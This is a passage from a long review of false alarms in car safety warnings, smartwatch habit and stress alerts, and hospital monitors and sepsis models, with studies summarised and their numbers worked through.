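Song and Wolfe suggest that people tolerate only a limited number of false alarms in one session. Their participants heard at least 20, while those in several simulator studies where warnings stayed useful heard eight or fewer. Song and Wolfe also point out that in a continuous drive, people can often imagine a reason for a false alarm and so see it as unnecessary rather than false. Their participants had little chance to do that because they watched clips of only a few seconds from strangers' dashcams, so most of the false alarms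 probably seemed random.

False alarms may not have been the cause. The second experiment also added a harder decision and clips with no hazard, and the typical response took 1.67 seconds, compared with 0.28 in the first. A third experiment could test this by keeping the hazard-free clips but never beeping during them. If people used the beeps then, false alarms would be the likely explanation.

### When the first alert is false

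In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) studied how much a single false alarm matters. They tested an in-car alert that prompts drivers to make way for an ambulance or police car coming up behind. The alert is based on the emergency vehicle's most probable route, so if the ambulance or police car leaves that route, drivers ahead are warned about a vehicle that never arrives, and they never learn why.

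Weibull and colleagues had 80 people aged 19 to 85 drive for about half an hour on a simulated motorway, mostly in the left lane at 120 km/h. Each driver got three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching, one of them false. The alerts started 18 seconds before the vehicle was due to pass. Half of the drivers heard a voice, and the other half saw a message on the dashboard. The researchers measured how long each driver held up the emergency vehicle.

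| Order of alerts | Delay to the first real vehicle | Delay to the second real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.6 s | 3.6 s |
| False, true, true | 8.5 s | 4.0 s |

Drivers whose first alert was false held up the first real vehicle about seven seconds longer than drivers whose first alert was true. By the third alert, when everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The average delay was 3.4 seconds with the spoken alert and 5.4 seconds with the dashboard message.

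Weibull and colleagues conclude that drivers cope well with a false alert once they have had a true one, which may be too generous. The two groups ended up with similar delays partly because the delay in the group with a true first alert more than doubled after the false one. That increase wasn't significant, but with three alerts per person the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A short message saying that the ambulance had taken another road might help by explaining the alert, but the experiment didn't include one.

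### How often real warnings are false

Drivers in these experiments heard far more warnings than they would on the road. Lees and Lee cite a US government field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system on. It gave about one warning per 100 miles, and a little under half of the warnings were false (0.45 per 100 miles). In the simulator, drivers with the faulty systems heard about one alarm per mile. At the field-test rate, somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year would get about 45 false alarms, which is few enough to forget most of them but may still be far more than the number of near-crashes.

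That field test is about 20 years old, and modern cars have better sensors. According to Song and Wolfe, though, newer data from everyday driving still show that only a small proportion of forward collision warnings come before a near-collision. Many of the others are probably unnecessary, because a driver can close in quickly on the car ahead while intending to brake. They also cite two analyses of police crash records in which these warnings reduced crashes, so drivers benefit despite the false alarms.

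Speed-limit warnings are wrong more often, though how often depends on the measure. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for British insurers, tried three cars on real roads in 2026. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* reports that the worst car had the right limit for 91% of the distance but at only 74% of the places where the limit changed. The best scored 98% and 90%. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* identifies the worst car as the MG ZS and says it showed the wrong limit one time in four, but that rate applies only to changes in the limit, not to distance driven. The figure for changes is probably closer to what drivers notice, since a car that is wrong at a change starts beeping just after the driver has read the new sign.

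Missed warnings get less attention than false alarms because drivers seldom notice them. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines lane-keeping systems in production cars. These systems show the driver whether they can detect the lane markings. If the display shows a problem when there is none, the driver may start to discount its alerts. If the display stays normal while the camera has trouble detecting the markings, the driver may keep relying on the system and correct a drift too late.

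### Which warnings drivers switch off

The best evidence on whether drivers keep their warnings on comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its researchers checked the settings of cars brought to dealerships for servicing, mostly around Washington, DC. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an early study of Hondas. WTOP's *Study* (2017) covers a larger study at 14 dealerships, and IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) describes the most recent one.

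| Study | Lane warning or lane keeping on | Collision warning or automatic braking on |
|---|---|---|
| Early study of Hondas | One-third | All but one car |
| Reported in 2017 | 51% | 93% |
| Reported in 2024 | Almost 90% | 94% |

The Honda owners kept the collision warning on but switched off the lane warning in the same cars, so they can't have objected to warnings in general. A collision warning is rare and hard to ignore if it is true. A lane warning can sound many times on one trip, and it is often correct but useless, as when a driver deliberately crosses a line to pass a cyclist. WTOP reports that some drivers also complain of false alerts, for instance from unclear lane markings, but none of these studies recorded how many warnings were false.

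Part of the large increase since 2017 may have come from making lane warnings harder to switch off, so it doesn't necessarily mean that drivers have come to like them. IIHS credits growing awareness of safety technology and the work of car makers. But AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* adds that drivers were more likely to leave a system on if they could switch it off only through a settings menu, and that these designs were much rarer during the earlier study. It also notes that drivers can't switch off collision systems at all in many new cars.

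*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025) gives more detail on the 2024 study, which covered more than 2,000 cars from six manufacturers. The study included only systems that keep their last setting when the engine restarts, so it is a good record of what drivers chose, at least among owners who use branded dealerships in one American region. About 70% of drivers also kept visual speed warnings on, even though many drivers exceed the limit on purpose.

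British drivers report higher rates of switching off safety systems. In a January 2025 survey of 1,584 car owners by the consumer organisation Which?, more than half switched off at least one, according to CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*. They most often switched off speed assistance, followed by lane keeping. Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* reports that 30% turn off blind-spot monitoring at least some of the time. Someone who turns it off once a month would count towards that 30%, but would almost certainly look like a satisfied user at an American dealership.

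The surveys also suggest that people can find a system useful and still be bothered by it. Trans.info reports that almost 80% of German lorry drivers considered assistance systems useful, but about 53% felt bothered or distracted by warnings, interventions or false alarms, and just under 37% tended not to trust the systems. According to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*, about a third had received no briefing on how to use them. This lack of briefing matters if Lees and Lee are right, because drivers who don't know what a system responds to will see more of its alarms as random.

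Manufacturers know these systems can annoy drivers but have reasons to accept it. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham told Which?, as quoted by CarExpert, that a car set to intervene sooner is easier to insure and "also more annoying to drive". The insurer gains from a low threshold, while the driver puts up with the annoyance. Safety ratings may now favour less annoying systems. McNamara reported in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (November 2026) that Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP had vowed to improve driver assistance.

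Graded warnings, which grow stronger with the danger, may work better than a single all-or-nothing warning. Song and Wolfe cite a simulator study in which drivers trusted the graded warnings more and had fewer inappropriate reactions to unnecessary alarms.

### Cars that brake for nothing

A driver can ignore a mistaken beep, but in phantom braking, when a car brakes for no apparent reason, the car has already braked by the time the driver notices. In February 2022 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months from owners whose cars had braked suddenly at motorway speeds while driver assistance was on. Owners said the braking was random and often happened several times on one trip.

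In the same month, NHTSA began investigating Honda Accords and CR-Vs over automatic emergency braking with nothing in the way. In 2024 it widened the investigation to about three million cars. Honda told the regulator that some owners might not have understood the system's limits. That could be true, but braking still seems random to an owner who can't work out why it happened, even if engineers can explain it.

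Complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake by mistake. The 354 Tesla complaints amount to about one for every 1,200 cars, but most people who experience sudden braking never write to a regulator, and some who do may have overlooked a real hazard.

A software update can suddenly cause false alarms. In October 2021, Tesla sent some customers a new version of its test software for automated driving, and their cars began to give false collision warnings or brake unexpectedly. What these drivers had learned about when to believe the warnings no longer applied. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars and fixed the problem with another update.

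According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, a car that misreads the speed limit may brake or accelerate harshly if its adaptive cruise control is on. Thatcham worries that drivers who get wrong limits will lose confidence and switch the technology off.

Mistaken braking also endangers the driver behind, who can't switch the system off or tell that the road ahead is clear. It is more harmful than a mistaken beep, so the threshold for braking should be higher. NHTSA's 2024 rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars includes two tests for false alarms. The car must drive over a steel plate of the sort that covers roadworks, and pass between two parked cars, without braking hard either time. These are familiar causes of false alarms, but two tests can't cover everything that a car might mistake for an obstacle.

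### Distraction warnings in Europe

European drivers have had little choice about getting most of these systems. *Vehicle safety technology*, a report by the British road-safety charity Brake, lists automatic emergency braking, speed assistance and drowsiness warnings among the features that the EU's General Safety Regulation made compulsory. The regulation has also required distraction warnings in newly approved models since July 2024 and in every new car since July 2026.

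The distraction warning system tracks where the driver is looking, usually with a camera near the steering wheel. At 50 km/h or more, it must warn a driver who has looked down, for instance at a phone in the lap, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. The car must show a visual warning and add a sound or vibration. The distraction and drowsiness systems must not both warn the driver about the same behaviour. The regulation also prohibits keeping the data longer than the system needs them or sharing them with third parties.

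A shorter time limit would catch more dangerous glances but also more harmless ones, such as a look at the heating controls. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds, and at 130 km/h about 126 metres, so the rule already allows a long glance on a motorway. Like the webcam monitors, it doesn't cover a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else.

If the camera tracks the driver's eyes correctly, she will easily understand a warning she doesn't need, because she knows she was looking down. If the camera loses her eyes behind sunglasses or mistakes a look at the mirror for a look at a phone, the warning will seem random. The experiments suggest that warnings that seem random will do more to make drivers stop responding.

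People who trust a system more seem to tolerate more of these mistakes. In *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment* (2025), a survey about cameras and sensors that detect distraction or drunkenness, most drivers wanted few false alarms, but those who trusted the systems more accepted more false alarms and more missed cases. The survey can't show whether drivers accept errors because they trust the systems or trust the systems because errors don't bother them much.

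Drivers can switch the distraction warning off, but it comes back on each time the car starts. Lane keeping usually does the same, in part so that cars keep their high safety ratings, as the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* explains. This protects drivers who switch a warning off in irritation and forget about it, but a driver who gets false alarms every day has to switch the warning off every day. A dealership study like the American ones couldn't measure how many Europeans do so, since nearly every car would arrive with the warning on. Researchers would need records from the cars showing how soon after starting drivers switch it off.

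## Smartwatches that react to habits and stress

Several research teams have built watches that detect nail-biting, smoking or stress and respond with a vibration or a message. Researchers call this a just-in-time intervention because it tries to help at the moment a person needs it. Anyone annoyed by the watch can take it off, whereas a European driver who silences a distraction warning gets it back the next time the car starts. Although a false alert about a habit takes only a glance at the wrist, and doesn't send out an ambulance as a false crash alert can, it can still feel like an accusation.

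### A watch that learns a habit

*WatchGuardian* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lets people choose which habit the watch should react to, such as nail-biting, leg-shaking or head-scratching. It starts with a published model that had learned general patterns of movement from more than 700,000 days of wrist recordings. The researchers trained it further on finer hand activities, such as writing, and on ten people's ordinary behaviour indoors, so it would learn what to ignore.

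The wearer then performs the habit a few times for ten seconds each, with short pauses in between. Software makes many altered copies of these recordings, some slightly slower and some with added noise, and uses them to train a small final layer that separates the habit from everything else. In use, the system checks the latest five seconds of movement ten times a second. If it detects the habit in three checks in a row, the watch vibrates and shows a reminder. It then waits at least five minutes before doing so again.

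Lei and colleagues tested the detector on recordings from 26 people. It was right 77% of the time after learning from one example, 85% after five and 88% after ten. But the recordings alternated ten seconds of the habit with five seconds of something else, so the habit was present two-thirds of the time. Habits like nail-biting are usually much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alerts would be false.

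### Detection compared with a timer

Twenty-one of the 26 also wore the watch while viewing videos in a quiet room on two separate days. Each session had 30 minutes without reminders, then 90 minutes with them, then 10 without. On one day the watch vibrated when it detected the habit, and on the other it vibrated every ten minutes whatever the person was doing. The researchers used video recordings to measure how long people spent on the habit.

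| | Alerts based on detection | Reminder every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alerts | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Time on the habit while alerts were on (first 30 minutes = 100%) | 36% | 65% |
| Time on the habit in the last 10 minutes | 14% | 38% |
| Usability score (0–100) | 73.3 | 66.8 |
| Change in self-rated habit strength | −4.2 | −5.5 |

Time spent on the habit and usability differed significantly, but habit strength did not (p = 0.25), which is unsurprising because a habit of many years is unlikely to weaken in two hours. The advantage of detection looked larger for people watching something engaging (42 percentage points) than something dull (14), but this contrast fell just short of significance.

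This is fairly good evidence that timing matters, because each person tried both versions and the order varied. It doesn't show how much reminders help, because every session included them. People still did the habit less after the reminders stopped, which could be a lasting effect or just the result of sitting in a room for two hours.

Lei and colleagues deliberately built some false alarms into the design. To keep the number of alerts similar in both versions, they made the watch vibrate if it had detected nothing by the end of a 20-minute period. Someone who had stopped biting their nails would therefore still get an alert for it. The researchers had video of every session, but they don't report how many alerts were false.

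### Excuses, tests and stronger vibrations

One participant, P08, first looked for other explanations when the watch made mistakes, but became frustrated as the mistakes continued and eventually put the occasional correct detection down to "just luck". That may have been fair, because a watch that vibrates at random will sometimes do so at the right moment, so a few correct detections among many errors are weak evidence that it can detect anything. Lei and colleagues suggest that early mistakes are especially damaging, though the experiments on error timing described earlier don't agree on this.

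A participant with the same number, presumably the same person, also described trying to resist the urge so that the watch wouldn't catch them. If it was the same person, the detector still had an effect on them even though they distrusted it.

Other participants tested the watch. P18 felt caught at first, then noticed that it missed small movements and experimented to work out when it would react. Eventually P18 lost the urge to perform the habit at all. P17 set it off for fun when the video was boring. Tests like these are a quick way to learn how reliable a detector is. They are easy when the wearer can produce the condition at will, but nobody can test a collision warning this way.

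P19 got reminders even after managing to stop for a while, and took them as a sign of progress, "like receiving a reward". Some of these reminders may have been the deliberate false alarms. But P02 said the ten-minute reminders felt random and machine-like.

Three participants thought the watch vibrated more strongly when it was detecting their habit, although the vibration was identical in both sessions. When the researchers explained this afterwards, one of them asked, "Are you sure it's really the same setting?" Some also thought they had performed the habit more often in that session, but video showed they had done it less. Lei and colleagues suspect that being caught draws attention to the alert and makes people feel they have done something wrong. If that is right, turning down the vibration may do little for someone who complains that alerts are too strong.

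### Stress alerts for veterans

WatchGuardian's wearers can see whether their hand is in their mouth, but stress is harder to check. In *Ride, Track, and Recover*, Ta, Salgin and colleagues (2026) gave Apple Watches to American veterans with symptoms of post-traumatic stress, some of whom took part in a week-long cycling event. A model used heart rate and movement to detect hyperarousal, a state of heightened tension and alertness. The watch then asked whether to record a moment of stress, and the wearer answered yes or no.

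The 14 veterans with usable data took part for up to 48 days. They confirmed 1,519 alerts and rejected 907, so they judged 63% of the answered alerts correct. But the average veteran confirmed only 43%, and individual rates ranged from 1% to 100%. The overall rate is higher because the veterans who answered the most alerts also tended to confirm a larger share of them.

The veterans' comments afterwards were more favourable. Of the 12 who filled in a final survey, eight called the detection accurate and five questioned it or found it too sensitive, so at least one person did both. Individual estimates differed, possibly because the detection worked better for some wearers than for others. One said it was right 80% of the time, while another thought more than half of the alerts were false and sometimes counted six or more.

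Eight of 12 people called the watch accurate, although half of the group had confirmed fewer than about 40% of their alerts. They may have best remembered the alerts that were impressively accurate. One veteran said the watch had sometimes reacted before they were aware of anything. Others may have pressed "no" because they were busy, since several people found it hard to deal with alerts at work. The counts include only answered alerts, so they don't show how many the veterans ignored.

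People with worse symptoms confirmed a larger share of their alerts. Ta and colleagues suggest that these people notice their bodies more, or that their stress is easier to detect. A simpler explanation is that they have a higher base rate of stress, meaning they are stressed more often. If a detector catches 80% of stressful moments and wrongly flags 20% of calm ones, 31% of its alerts will be right for someone who is stressed in 10% of the moments it checks. For someone who is stressed half the time, 80% will be right, so the same watch would seem much more reliable.

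The veterans also recorded 752 moments of stress themselves. If the watch hadn't already flagged these, it missed about a third of all the moments they reported. The trial can't show whether the alerts helped, because all three groups received them and one group had only three people.

### When the wearer's feeling is the only check

A veteran may answer "no" to a stress alert for several reasons. The sensor may have misread the pulse, or the heart may have been racing from excitement or a steep hill. The veteran may also have been tense without noticing it, in which case the alert was right. Telling these cases apart would require a separate measure of stress, and there is no agreed one.

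A user's "yes" to an alert isn't firm evidence either. *Dice in the Black Box* (2018) describes a small pilot study of a system that claimed to detect people's mood but gave random readings. Nearly twice as many users rated it accurate as inaccurate. They seem to have looked for signs that it was right instead of testing whether it was wrong, so some of the 1,519 confirmed alerts may have been false too.

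A correct detection can also be useless. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (2025), two researchers recorded their own stressful events and noted when they wanted help. They wanted it on only half of the days with at least one such event. Rushing for a flight or feeling hungry was stressful, but they didn't need a watch to intervene. Alerts about such events resemble Lees and Lee's unnecessary alarms, because the wearer can see the cause but doesn't need the warning.

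Correct alerts can also be a burden when there are too many. The watch in *SocialPulse* (2026) detects conversations and asks the wearer to confirm them. Eleven people tested it and confirmed 73% of 343 detections, but they found the frequent notifications tiresome on days when they met a lot of people. The researchers then limited the watch to four notifications an hour.

*How Many Times Do People Usually Experience Different Kinds of Stressors* (Neupane, Saha and colleagues, 2025) analyses the largest set of answers, which comes from a 100-day study. A watch sent people about five prompts a day when their bodies showed possible signs of stress, and they answered about four. Out of 24,459 answers from 68 people, 9,797 (40%) named a clear source of stress. The study also sent prompts for events that the model rated as unlikely to be stressful, so the 40% doesn't measure the detector's precision.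 Including these events is useful because prompts about only the strongest detections wouldn't reveal what the detector misses.

Neupane and colleagues expected people who answered more prompts to name a stressor less often, and adjusted for this. The estimated decline was tiny and too uncertain to confirm. But they included only people who had answered prompts at every level of likelihood, which would leave out anyone who gave up early. So the study provides little evidence of how many people tire of such prompts.

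### Can a mistaken alert cause worry?

Most people seem to trust themselves over the watch. Dritsa and Houben (2025), in *The Data-Expectation Gap*, lent fitness trackers to 16 people for three weeks and then interviewed them. Fourteen said they ignored readings that contradicted how they felt. One had learned to ignore another watch she had owned because it often rated her "100% stressed" when she was cycling home.

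Some people did change their minds. One man was happy with his night's sleep until he saw a poor score, and then felt demotivated for the day. On another occasion he was stressed, saw that his heart rate was normal and calmed down. Dritsa and Houben also describe two experiments. In one, Hollis and colleagues showed people the same kind of skin measurement, labelled as either stress or engagement. People became more stressed when they saw the stress label and less stressed when they saw the engagement label. In the other, false feedback showing a lower heart rate reduced people's anxiety during a stressful task.

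Therefore, a mistaken stress alert can probably cause some of the stress it reports. The wearer may then answer "yes", and the system will count the alert as correct. None of these experiments shows how long the effect lasts or how large it is in someone who already gets several alerts a day.

Heart-rhythm alerts allow a better test because doctors can check them. Tran, Filippaios and colleagues (*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, 2023) studied people over 50 who had had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood to the brain. For two weeks, the participants wore a watch that checked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, and a medical patch that recorded the heart's electrical activity. Ten of the 15 people who got an alert had no atrial fibrillation according to the patch.

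Tran and colleagues compared these ten with 70 people who had received no alerts. Anxiety scores didn't change significantly. But the people with false alerts rated their physical health lower than before (by 7.5 points relative to the others) and felt less confident about managing their symptoms (by 8.3 points). Nearly all of the drop in physical health ratings came from the five people who had more than two false alerts, whose ratings fell by 14 points, while ratings barely changed among those with one or two.

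The result is suggestive, but it depends on very few people, and false alerts weren't randomly assigned. Of the 35 false alerts, 11 came from other irregular heartbeats, which people may have felt and which could have lowered their ratings even if the alerts had no effect. Still, unchanged anxiety doesn't mean that false alerts are harmless, since a person can lose confidence in their own health without scoring higher on an anxiety questionnaire.

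Tran and colleagues later ran the same recordings through a model trained on about 60 times more data, and false alerts fell from 35 to six.

### Accusing someone of smoking

Someone who has given up smoking may take a false alert personally. For *AI-Driven Urge Regulation Assistant (AURA)*, Antoni, Lam and colleagues (2026) interviewed six male smokers and four male ex-smokers about a planned watch that would predict cravings. One man said that if he got a false alert after a long time without smoking, he would be "very pissed off and probably uninstall the app". Another worried that an inaccurate watch would disturb him.

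The first man also feared that an alert might make him think about smoking when he hadn't been. A false alarm could then cause the condition it reports.

Some of the men liked the idea of a watch that would tell a partner or friend when they smoked, because they wouldn't be able to hide it. One admitted that he had lied to a former girlfriend about smoking. But if the watch mistakes eating crisps for smoking, it will wrongly tell a man's wife that he smoked, and he may find it hard to prove that he didn't. The man who had lied wanted the watch to prompt him before it told anyone else, which could let him correct a mistake but also hide a real cigarette.

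The men made these predictions after seeing the product only in pictures. A real trial gives a calmer impression. In *Presenting and Evaluating a Smartwatch-Based Intervention for Smoking Relapse (StopWatch)*, Stone, Essery and colleagues (2024) gave a watch to 20 daily smokers who wanted to quit. The watch recognised the hand movements of smoking and then showed a supportive message or the number of cigarettes smoked that day. Eighteen completed the two weeks and the final questionnaire.

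Six of the 18 participants listed inaccurate detections as a drawback of the watch. But according to the watch's records, only two had many false alarms, and most had one or none. One person wrote, "False positives made me think of smoking", which is what the man in the interviews had feared.

On average, people reported wearing the watch on nearly 13 of the 14 days. Asked why they had taken it off, they mentioned its short battery life (11 people), discomfort, its appearance, and activities such as sport, sleep and showers. Nobody mentioned false alarms. Of the two who didn't complete the study, one declined to give feedback and the other stopped replying and kept the watch, so their reasons are unknown.

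The trial doesn't refute the man who said he would uninstall the app, because it lasted only two weeks and participants received £50 for completing it. They were also daily smokers at the start, so the watch was usually right about them. In an earlier test, it caught 78% of cigarettes, and 88% of its detections were correct. For someone who smokes ten a day, that means about eight correct detections and one false one each day. If that person quits, the correct detections disappear, but eating and drinking can still set off false ones, so every alert is wrong and the person has more reason than anyone to resent it.

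The formula for the best threshold, given at the start, implies that the watch should require stronger evidence the longer someone has gone without a cigarette, because smoking has become rarer. But Stone and colleagues point out that a first lapse often leads to a full return to smoking, so missing it is also more harmful, which is a reason not to raise the threshold too far. A message that asks whether the person has smoked, instead of assuming it, might make a lower threshold easier to accept, but neither study tested this.

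### How older people judge a watch

People rarely know how often a watch is wrong, so they judge it by other things. For *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. Many had relied on price and brand when choosing a device. One bought a device costing over 300 yuan instead of one costing over 70, because the cheaper one seemed "more like a toy".

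Participants took a busy display as a sign that the device was doing a lot. One participant, P2, suspected that an earlier device had made up its data because it showed only a heart rate. The new one had curves and graphs that P2 couldn't explain but found convincing. Others trusted a device more if its numbers changed quickly, and less if it lost its connection or felt tight on the wrist. Comfort is somewhat relevant, since poor contact with the skin can spoil a measurement, but the number of graphs doesn't indicate how accurate a device is.

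Over time, people also compared readings with how they felt. One person believed a poor sleep score only on days when they were tired. Another trusted the device more during runs, when they had found it accurate, than when sitting still, when its readings were sometimes strange. Meng and colleagues call the difference between what users can see and what they need to know an "observability gap". They didn't test the devices, so they can't say whether users were right to trust them.

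Wearers can judge a reading of tiredness or effort reasonably well by how they feel, but this works badly for conditions they may not feel, such as atrial fibrillation. Wearers who believe only the alerts that match how they feel will dismiss alerts about problems they haven't noticed, and will accept a false alert on a day when they happen to feel unwell.

Explaining what a device measures might help. *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021), a study of people with automatic stress trackers, found that many didn't know how the device sensed stress. One wondered why his readings disappeared every day around 11 o'clock, until the researchers told him that the device measured stress only when he was still. Meng and colleagues suggest that devices should show how good the signal is and in which situations their readings are less reliable, and should distinguish general wellness prompts from medically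 grounded alerts. They haven't yet tested whether older people would give such information more weight than the price.

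## Hospital monitors, sepsis warnings and colonoscopy markers

Hospitals are a good place to see how a steady stream of needless alarms affects people who have to live with them. A nurse can't remove a patient's heart monitor the way someone tired of a smartwatch can take it off, and she hears alarms from several patients throughout her shift. Many hospitals also use newer systems, built on trained models, that warn of sepsis or mark suspicious spots on a colonoscopy video. Staff respond quite differently to each of these systems.

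### Bedside monitors

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 40 patients at an American children's hospital and their 36 nurses. Half of the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on an ordinary ward. Up to six cameras in each room covered the monitor, the child and every door and window. A research assistant judged each alarm in the 210 hours of video, and a doctor checked the judgements.

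The cameras recorded 5,070 alarms. The researchers left out of the analysis one child in intensive care who set off 1,430 of them in five hours, about one every 13 seconds. For the 2,445 alarms about a patient's condition (the rest came mostly from equipment), they asked whether the reading was right and whether the alarm called for action, meaning that it led, or should have led, to treating the child or consulting a colleague at the bedside.

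| | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Reading wrong | 24% | 61% |
| Reading right, no action needed | 63% | 38% |
| Action needed | 13% | 1% |

Sensor errors explain many of the needless alarms on the ward, where only a quarter of the low-oxygen alarms were based on a correct reading. In intensive care the readings were mostly right. There, 95% of heart-rate alarms were correct but only 1% needed action, so the alarm limits were flagging changes that needed no response.

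Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Most of the intensive care alarms were correct if the monitor is meant to detect a heart rate above the limit, but 87% were false if it is meant to detect a child who needs help. Bonafide and colleagues avoid the words "true" and "false" for this reason. A nurse deciding whether to walk to the room needs to know whether the child needs help.

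### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues then looked at 647 alarms that could have signalled something life-threatening and went off when no nurse or doctor was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window, and compared each response time with the number of needless alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
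|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses were slower at every level of exposure. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses got much slower. In both places, the two groups with higher exposure differed significantly from the lowest group but not from each other.

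Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue could explain it. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for other factors, such as how busy the nurse was or how ill the child was. They also mostly recruited nurses whose patients had especially noisy monitors. The top group in intensive care contains only 27 alarms, which may have come from very few children.

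Another problem with attributing the result to fatigue is that the researchers counted alarms from the same child. A nurse who had answered 80 needless alarms from one bed had learned that the next alarm from it was less likely to matter, so even a rested nurse who reasoned perfectly would have slowed down.

Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports on a larger follow-up study, in which Bonafide and colleagues filmed 38 nurses and 100 children and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action. This time they could adjust for other factors. When they did, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, though several other things did.

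| Circumstance | Median response | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| Nurse has one patient (compared with more than two) | 3.5 min | 10.6 min |
| Nurse has less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Child is under the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min |
| Child has already had an alarm that needed action | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| No family member in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

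Most of these make sense as guesses about whether the child is in danger. Nurses ran to the alarms most likely to mean cardiac arrest, came faster to children who had already needed help, and took longer when a parent was there to call for help. Bonafide and colleagues similarly conclude that nurses intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. Parents' presence may not slow nurses everywhere, though. In a neonatal unit with private rooms, a significant number of nurses said they responded faster when parents were present, according to *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*.

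The best evidence doesn't support the idea that each needless alarm makes a nurse slower to answer the next, but it doesn't rule out fatigue over a longer period. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that responses took 15% longer with every hour of the shift. If that increase compounds over 12 hours, a response in the last hour takes more than four times as long as one in the first. Nurses hear more alarms as a shift goes on, so adjusting for hours worked may hide part of the alarms' effect. Bonafide and colleagues suspect that years of needless alarms may matter more than the last two hours of them. New nurses' quicker responses fit this idea, but experienced nurses may also just be better at telling which alarms can wait.

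Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were useful, so dropping everything for each one is justified only if the benefit of a useful response outweighs the combined harm of about 234 wasted ones. It surely does when a child's heart is stopping. The nurse's decision is still hard because she can also finish what she is doing with another child and respond in ten minutes. That delay does little harm for about 234 of every 235 alarms, but in the remaining case a child may die.

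Surveys of nurses give similar but weaker evidence. In *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of seven studies, 95% of the nurses in one survey often felt burdened by alarms, and 59% blamed badly set limits. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found that nurses who trusted alarms less because of false ones also scored higher for alarm fatigue, although all the factors analysed explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* found only a weak link between alarm fatigue scores and nurses' reasons for missing care tasks. Nurses in such surveys report both the cause and the effect, so some of the link may come from nurses who are unhappy at work and rate everything badly.

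### How monitors differ from trained models

The monitors in Bonafide's first study mostly compared a measurement with a preset limit. A doctor picked one of four profiles based on the child's age, and only a doctor's order could change the limits afterwards. The monitors did not use a model trained on data to recognize a deteriorating child.

Much of the arithmetic is the same for an alarm limit as for a trained model, but the meaning of a limit is obvious. A nurse who sees a heart rate of 182 knows why the alarm sounded and can ask for a higher limit if 182 is normal for this child.

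A trained model can combine dozens of measurements, so it may separate sick patients from well ones better than any single limit could, but staff may not be able to tell why it raised an alert. A model can also get worse when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The study notes that this could happen without the model becoming less accurate, since even correct alerts are disruptive when staff have no time to act on them.

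### Two sepsis warnings

Sepsis occurs when the body's runaway response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs look like those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that gave each patient a sepsis risk score, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Of these, 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 cases. If stays had been flagged at random, about 7% of those flagged would have involved sepsis.

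Many of those 843 alerts gave doctors no new information. Only 183 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so the hospital would have had about 38 alerts in all for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

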